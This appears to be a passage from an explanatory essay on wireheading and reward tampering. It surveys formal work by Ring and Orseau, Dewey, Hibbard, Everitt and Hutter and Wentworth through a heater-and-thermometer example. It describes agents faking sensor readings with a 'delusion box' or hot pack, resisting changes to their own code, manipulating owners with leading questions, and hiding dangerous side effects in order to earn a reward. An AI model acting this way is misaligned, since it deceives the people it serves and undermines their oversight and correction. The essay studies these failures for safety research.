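Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, w is the weight the agent gives to that time step, and ρ(o|ha) is the probability it assigns to the next observation. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

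Ring and Orseau then put a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d for the box. If the environment produces the observation oₑ, the agent receives d(oₑ). The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output any observation. Let P be the probability that the agent, after exploring, assigns to such a box existing. Ring and Orseau consider four agents with different utility functions.

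A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to output a reward of 1. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, using the box gives an expected reward of more than P per step. If the box exists and the agent leaves it alone, the agent can get an average reward of r̄. The expected reward per step from leaving the box alone is therefore less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always gives a reward of 1. This means the agent uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). The threshold is 0.67 when r̄ is 0.5 and 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9.

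A goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If the agent can fake the observations in n steps and obtain them honestly in m, it uses the box by the time P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. For a goal that takes five steps to achieve honestly and one step to fake, the threshold is 1/16.

A prediction-seeking agent receives 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. It will probably do this before it understands its environment, because it needs fewer wrong predictions to learn that its environment contains a box than to learn which of the many possible environments with a box it is in.

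A knowledge-seeking agent has the utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it assigned to the history h. It scores improbable histories highest because they rule out the most environments. Observations that it programs itself through the delusion box rule out nothing about the world beyond the box, so Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently. Their argument covers an agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

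They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. But its score doesn't depend on keeping anyone warm, and random observations can distract it. Each fair coin toss it observes halves ρ(h), so the screen of ten coin tosses that attracted the information-seeking agent would attract this one too.

The reward-seeking agent can still see the world while it uses the box, since it only has to replace the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world while they use it.

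Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a box already receives the maximum reward, so it only needs to prevent changes that would stop it from using the box. They argue that in a simplified case, where the only possible change turns the agent into a program that outputs 0 forever, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that only aims to preserve its code. A goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because watching for danger means receiving observations it might fail to predict. By the same reasoning, an agent that relies on the hot pack would have a reason to stop the owner from removing it.

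Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their agents also have unlimited computing power, whereas a planner that looks one hour ahead and can only switch a heater on or off won't discover how to use tape, whatever its score rewards.

### Dewey's observation-utility maximisers

In his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey proposed taking the reward signal away. The designer writes a utility function U over whole histories of actions and observations, and the agent takes the action a that maximises

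Σ P(h′|ha) U(h′),

where h′ runs over the complete histories that could follow. Dewey calls this an observation-utility maximiser.

The change removes one kind of tampering. If the owner rewards the agent by pressing a comfort button, a reward-seeking agent can hold the button down. An observation-utility maximiser gains nothing by doing this unless U depends on the button. It also has no reason to replace U with a function that always returns 1, because it evaluates that plan with its current U. If U counts "warm" readings, changing U does not produce more of them.

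The hot pack does produce extra "warm" readings, so an agent with this U still uses it. The designer could make U return 0 for any history in which the agent tapes something to the thermometer, since the history includes the agent's actions. But the agent could also hold the thermometer, put it in the oven or light a candle under it, and the designer would have to anticipate every such trick.

Dewey proves that any agent can take this form. Let A be an agent whose next action is a function of its history. Define

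U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises this U gets 1 only by acting as A would at every step, so it behaves exactly like A. The construction works for an agent that heats the room, an agent that uses the hot pack and an agent that spins in circles. (It doesn't fully cover agents that choose at random. No utility function can make a random choice strictly better than each of its possible results, so at best the maximiser would be indifferent.)

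The proof depends on allowing U to use the whole history, which is how it covers agents with inconsistent preferences. An agent that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can't be maximising a utility function defined only on A, B and C. But a history also records which options were on offer, so U can give 1 to "offered A and B, took A" and to "offered C and A, took C".

Another objection is that the construction doesn't explain A's behaviour, since the maximiser has to work out what A would do before it can score anything. That is true, but the proof is still useful to designers because it shows that "this agent maximises a utility function over its observations" is compatible with any deterministic behaviour. Dewey argues that reward-seeking agents tend to take control of their rewards, but observation-utility maximisers have no characteristic behaviour of this kind, because every deterministic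 agent can be described as one. A designer who wants to rule out the hot pack therefore has to rely on what U contains.

### Value learners

Dewey's own proposal is an agent that doesn't know its utility function. A value learner gives each candidate function a probability that depends on the history, P(U|h), and scores a future history by the average

Σ_U P(U|h) U(h).

The designer now has to specify how observations count as evidence for one U over another, instead of specifying the right U directly. If that rule is chosen carelessly, the agent will tamper again.

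Suppose the agent in the cold room assigns probability 0.7 to its owner preferring a warm room and 0.3 to the owner preferring a cool one. It scores 1 if the room ends up as the owner prefers. The agent can heat the room, which succeeds with probability 0.82 if the owner prefers warmth, or wait, which succeeds with probability 0.93 if the owner prefers a cool room. If it asks the owner first, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.853.

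The agent could instead ask a leading question that always makes the owner answer "cool". If the agent learns from the answer as though it were informative, it expects a score of 0.93, so it asks the leading question. If its learning rule accounts for the answer carrying no information, the odds stay at 70/30 and the agent's best choice after asking is to heat, with an expected score of 0.628, so it asks honestly.

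The careless rule lets the agent be certain of raising the probability of "cool" from 0.3 to 1. Under a sound rule, the average probability after the answer equals the probability before the question. *value learners and wireheading* makes this point about Dewey's formalism, but warns that designers may instead specify a starting utility function and rules for updating it, and that such a system can develop in surprising ways, including some that resemble wireheading. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studies when agents have a reason to steer what they learn about values, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason.

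### Scoring the inferred state

Hibbard's model-based utility handles the hot pack more directly by scoring the hidden states an agent infers from its actions and observations. The agent knows that it taped the pack to the thermometer, so a "warm" reading is no evidence about the room's temperature. The agent's belief that the room is warm stays at 0.07, so taping on the pack scores 0.07, while heating the room scores 0.82.

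In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard explains why this doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau. The agents that deceive themselves compute utility from observations alone, so they can't take into account that one of their own actions has cut them off from the environment. Hibbard also argues that a model-based agent has a reason to keep its sensors working, because it can increase its utility by estimating the hidden state more accurately. He adds that this reason disappears in a deterministic world, because once the agent has learned how such a world works, it can predict the state without looking.

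In active inference, the designer can make the same repair by writing preferences over hidden states. With a preference of 0.875 for a warm room, which matches the preference of 0.8 for "warm" readings, the risk over states is 0.01 for heating and 1.69 for the pack. The ambiguity is 0.325 for both, so heating has a much lower expected free energy.

Under some interpretations of active inference, using the pack is not a mistake. Da Costa and colleagues identify an agent's preferences with its steady state, the distribution it returns to after a disturbance. On this definition, an agent that always puts the pack back when it falls off prefers "warm" readings from a pack. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) goes further, comparing agents that "author their own sensorium" to organisms that construct their niches. An animal that lines its burrow changes what it will feel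 by changing its surroundings, as the agent does with the pack. The theory can describe both, but a designer who objects to one of them has to build that objection into the agent's preferences.

Scoring states also fails if the utility function depends on the wrong part of the state. The thermometer's condition is part of the world, so "the thermometer shows 'warm'" can be a fact about the hidden state. Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a utility agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensor if its utility ignores the sensor's condition. They also give a counterexample that lacks this restriction, in which the utility of a state equals whatever reward the sensor reports.

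An agent can also tamper with people instead of its sensor. Hibbard proposes an agent that learns a detailed model of every human, then asks the modelled humans to rate possible futures. If the ratings reflected the values people would have in each future, the agent could score well by changing what they want. Hibbard therefore has the agent use the values people hold when it starts to act. He also fixes the list of people at that time, so that the agent can't score well by creating people who are easy to please.

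### Reward as evidence

An agent that scores states needs a source for its utility function, and rewards are an easy way for people to express approval. Everitt and Hutter keep the rewards but have the agent treat them as evidence about an unknown utility function, an approach they call value reinforcement learning.

In their model, a person or program called the principal looks at the state s and gives a reward u*(s), where u* is the true utility function. The agent receives r = d(u*(s)), where d describes what the sensor does to the reward. An intact sensor leaves the reward unchanged, while a jammed one might always report 1.

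The agent has two sets of probabilities. B(r|s) is the probability of receiving reward r in state s, taking the sensor's condition into account. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, which also implies a probability C(r|s) that state s deserves reward r. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) B(r|s) C(u|s,r) u(s),

with the sum running over states, rewards and utility functions.

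This alone doesn't prevent tampering. The agent updates C as if each reward were genuine, so after receiving r in state s it considers only utility functions with u(s) = r. The average utility is then r, and V(a) equals the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to a function that scores losing as −1 and 1/3 to one that scores it as 1. Both score the neutral position as 0. If the program loses and jams its sensor at 1, it infers that losing scores 1, so V(a) is 1. The neutral position is worth only 0, so the program chooses to lose.

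Their remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to,

B(r|s) = C(r|s) for every reward r.

The probability the agent assigns to receiving a reward must match the probability it assigns to that reward being correct for the state. Losing with a jammed sensor fails this test because the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that 1 is the correct reward for losing.

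For any allowed action, the agent's average belief about u after the reward equals its belief beforehand, a condition that Everitt and Hutter adapt from Armstrong. The value then simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s).

The reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. In the chess example, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn, because the reward it actually receives changes its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where you learn whether there is milk from what you see inside, not from deciding to look.

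An agent that maximised the simplified formula directly would learn nothing if C never changed. If C changed with each reward, the agent's future self would pursue a different average utility, so the present agent would have a reason to prevent the learning. An agent using the original formula has no such reason, because it values its actions by what it will believe after the reward.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with five inner states, four sensor conditions, seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always jammed its sensor at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an intact sensor. Two well-chosen states that the designer knew to be free of tampering were enough to work out C from B, so the agent didn't need a list of every state with an intact sensor.

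The restriction only compares probabilities, so it allows any tampering that leaves them equal. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where the reward would have been 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter say the restriction also allows this fault, and one that swaps 1 and −1, when the program loses, but their own definition rules out both. The stuck sensor always reports 0, which can't be the true reward for losing, and the swapped sensor reports 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. They acknowledge that the agent might damage its sensor by accident, or that someone else might tamper with it.

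The test is also strict, because it covers every state that has any chance of occurring. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the sensor fails. In a real room, every action might carry such a chance, which would leave the agent with no allowed action. Everitt and Hutter assume at least one action is always allowed, and they ask whether the condition could be required only on average. Their results cover just one action and one reward.

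Choosing the candidate functions is also difficult. If one of them is "whatever the sensor reports", it fits every reward perfectly, even those from a jammed sensor, so no reward can be evidence against it. The designer has to exclude that function or give it a low enough probability at the start.

### The pointers problem

All these repairs require someone to pick out the intended quantity. The designer of the room's model did so by naming a variable "warm", but a learned model's variables don't come with such names.

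Suppose the agent learns its model from a year of readings taken before anyone uses a hot pack. During that year, the air in the room and the air at the sensor always have the same temperature. A model with one variable for both predicts the readings perfectly and is simpler than a model with two. If the designer attaches the utility to that variable, the agent could expect the pack to make the variable "warm" and would then use the pack after all.

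Even if the model has two variables, the data may not show which one the designer cares about. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent with two hypotheses that fit all its past rewards. Reward is whatever arrives through the reward channel under the first hypothesis, and how satisfied the agent's operators are under the second. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying to take over the channel, just to find out which hypothesis is true.

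In the room, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that reward depends on "warm" readings or on the room being warm. Heating has an expected reward of 0.788 and the pack 0.485, so trying the pack once lowers expected reward by 0.303. But if reward depends on the readings, the agent would gain an extra 0.144 in every later hour by using the pack, an average of 0.072 over the two hypotheses. If one trial settled the question and each hour began like the first, the expected gains would make up for this loss after five more hours.

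The paper proposes a pessimistic agent, which assigns each action the lowest value it has under any hypothesis the agent considers plausible. The pack is then worth 0.07 and heating is worth 0.756, so the agent chooses heating and never runs the trial. This works only if the agent considers the intended hypothesis plausible.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that what people value is a function of latent, or hidden, variables in their own models of the world. An AI might show someone pictures of two possible worlds and ask which is better. If a genocide is taking place out of view in one, the person will probably rank the worlds about equally, even though they would prefer the one without it. The result, according to *the pointers problem distilled*, is an AI that optimises people's estimates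 of what they value, and those estimates play the same role as the thermometer.

Waiting for better evidence doesn't always help. Someone might pay to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. The buyer cares whether the name is really there, but may never find out if an engineer leaves it off. A score over observations can't distinguish a plaque with the name from one without it, while a score over states can, provided the AI's model contains a variable for the engraving and the designer can find it.

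Some variables may have no counterpart in the new model. A person might want to avoid offending ghosts, but a more accurate model wouldn't contain any. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever an agent improves its model. Suppose the room's agent replaces "warm" with separate temperatures for the floor and the ceiling. Hot air rises, so an hour of heating often warms only the ceiling. The old utility function doesn't determine whether that counts as warm. Hibbard recommends that his agent relearn its model periodically, perhaps at every step, so this problem would recur.

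One reply is that a sufficiently capable AI will understand ordinary language, so people could pick out the variable by describing it. Wentworth answers that an AI can know what people mean without acting on it. Suppose training rewards an AI whenever someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it for a fusion generator design. Even if the AI knows exactly what the person wants, it would still be willing to supply a design whose dangerous side effects appear only after the button press. On this view, the designer has to find the right variable and also make the agent care about it. Another participant in the debate doubted that even finding the variable would be easy, since an AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out safety features that people take for granted.

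Language seems to narrow the first problem, because a description such as "the air people breathe, not the air at the sensor" excludes the hot pack without the designer having to list possible tricks. But if the designer then trains the agent with a reward for "warm" readings, the agent still gets the same reward whether the room is warm or a hot pack is heating the sensor.

### The case for scoring observations

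Given these difficulties, a designer may reasonably prefer to score observations, because such a score can be measured. An hour after heating, the designer can compare the predicted probability of a "warm" reading with the actual readings and correct the agent's model if they disagree. The designer can check a belief about the hidden state only through further observations.

An observation also keeps its meaning when the model changes. The agent can replace one temperature in its model with two, or a thousand, and "the thermometer shows 'warm'" remains the same event. Two agents with entirely different models can therefore share a preference over readings without agreeing on what the world contains.

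An agent can score the state of the world even if it learns about that state only through observations. The agent with a state-based score learns about the room only from its thermometer, but it still gives the pack 0.07, because it can predict that the pack will leave the room cold. Some people argue that every score must ultimately be about observations, because all knowledge of the world comes through the senses, but this confuses how an agent learns about the world with what it scores.

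The weakness of an observation score matters less if the agent can't reach the sensor. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* concludes that avoiding wireheading requires designs in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them. A thermometer high on the wall is enough for a heater with two settings, but if an agent can plan around obstacles, the designer has to be sure that tampering will always be harder than doing the task. Several thermometers in different places would help because the agent would need a hot pack for each one, and with enough thermometers, heating the room might be easier.

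Observation scores are most natural for organisms. According to *Active inference*, an agent in that theory ultimately aims to keep its characteristic form and persist over time, and it counts as successful if it maintains a consistent pattern of behaviour, even if it doesn't maximise reward. An animal's needs are largely conditions of its own body, which it senses from inside. If a shivering animal presses itself against a hot pack, it feels warmer because it is warmer. Bodily readings can still fail to match bodily needs, as when an artificial sweetener tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. An animal that relied on such signals would starve, so natural selection tends to keep the two close. The thermometer's owner has no such protection, because it is the owner, not the agent, who gets cold.
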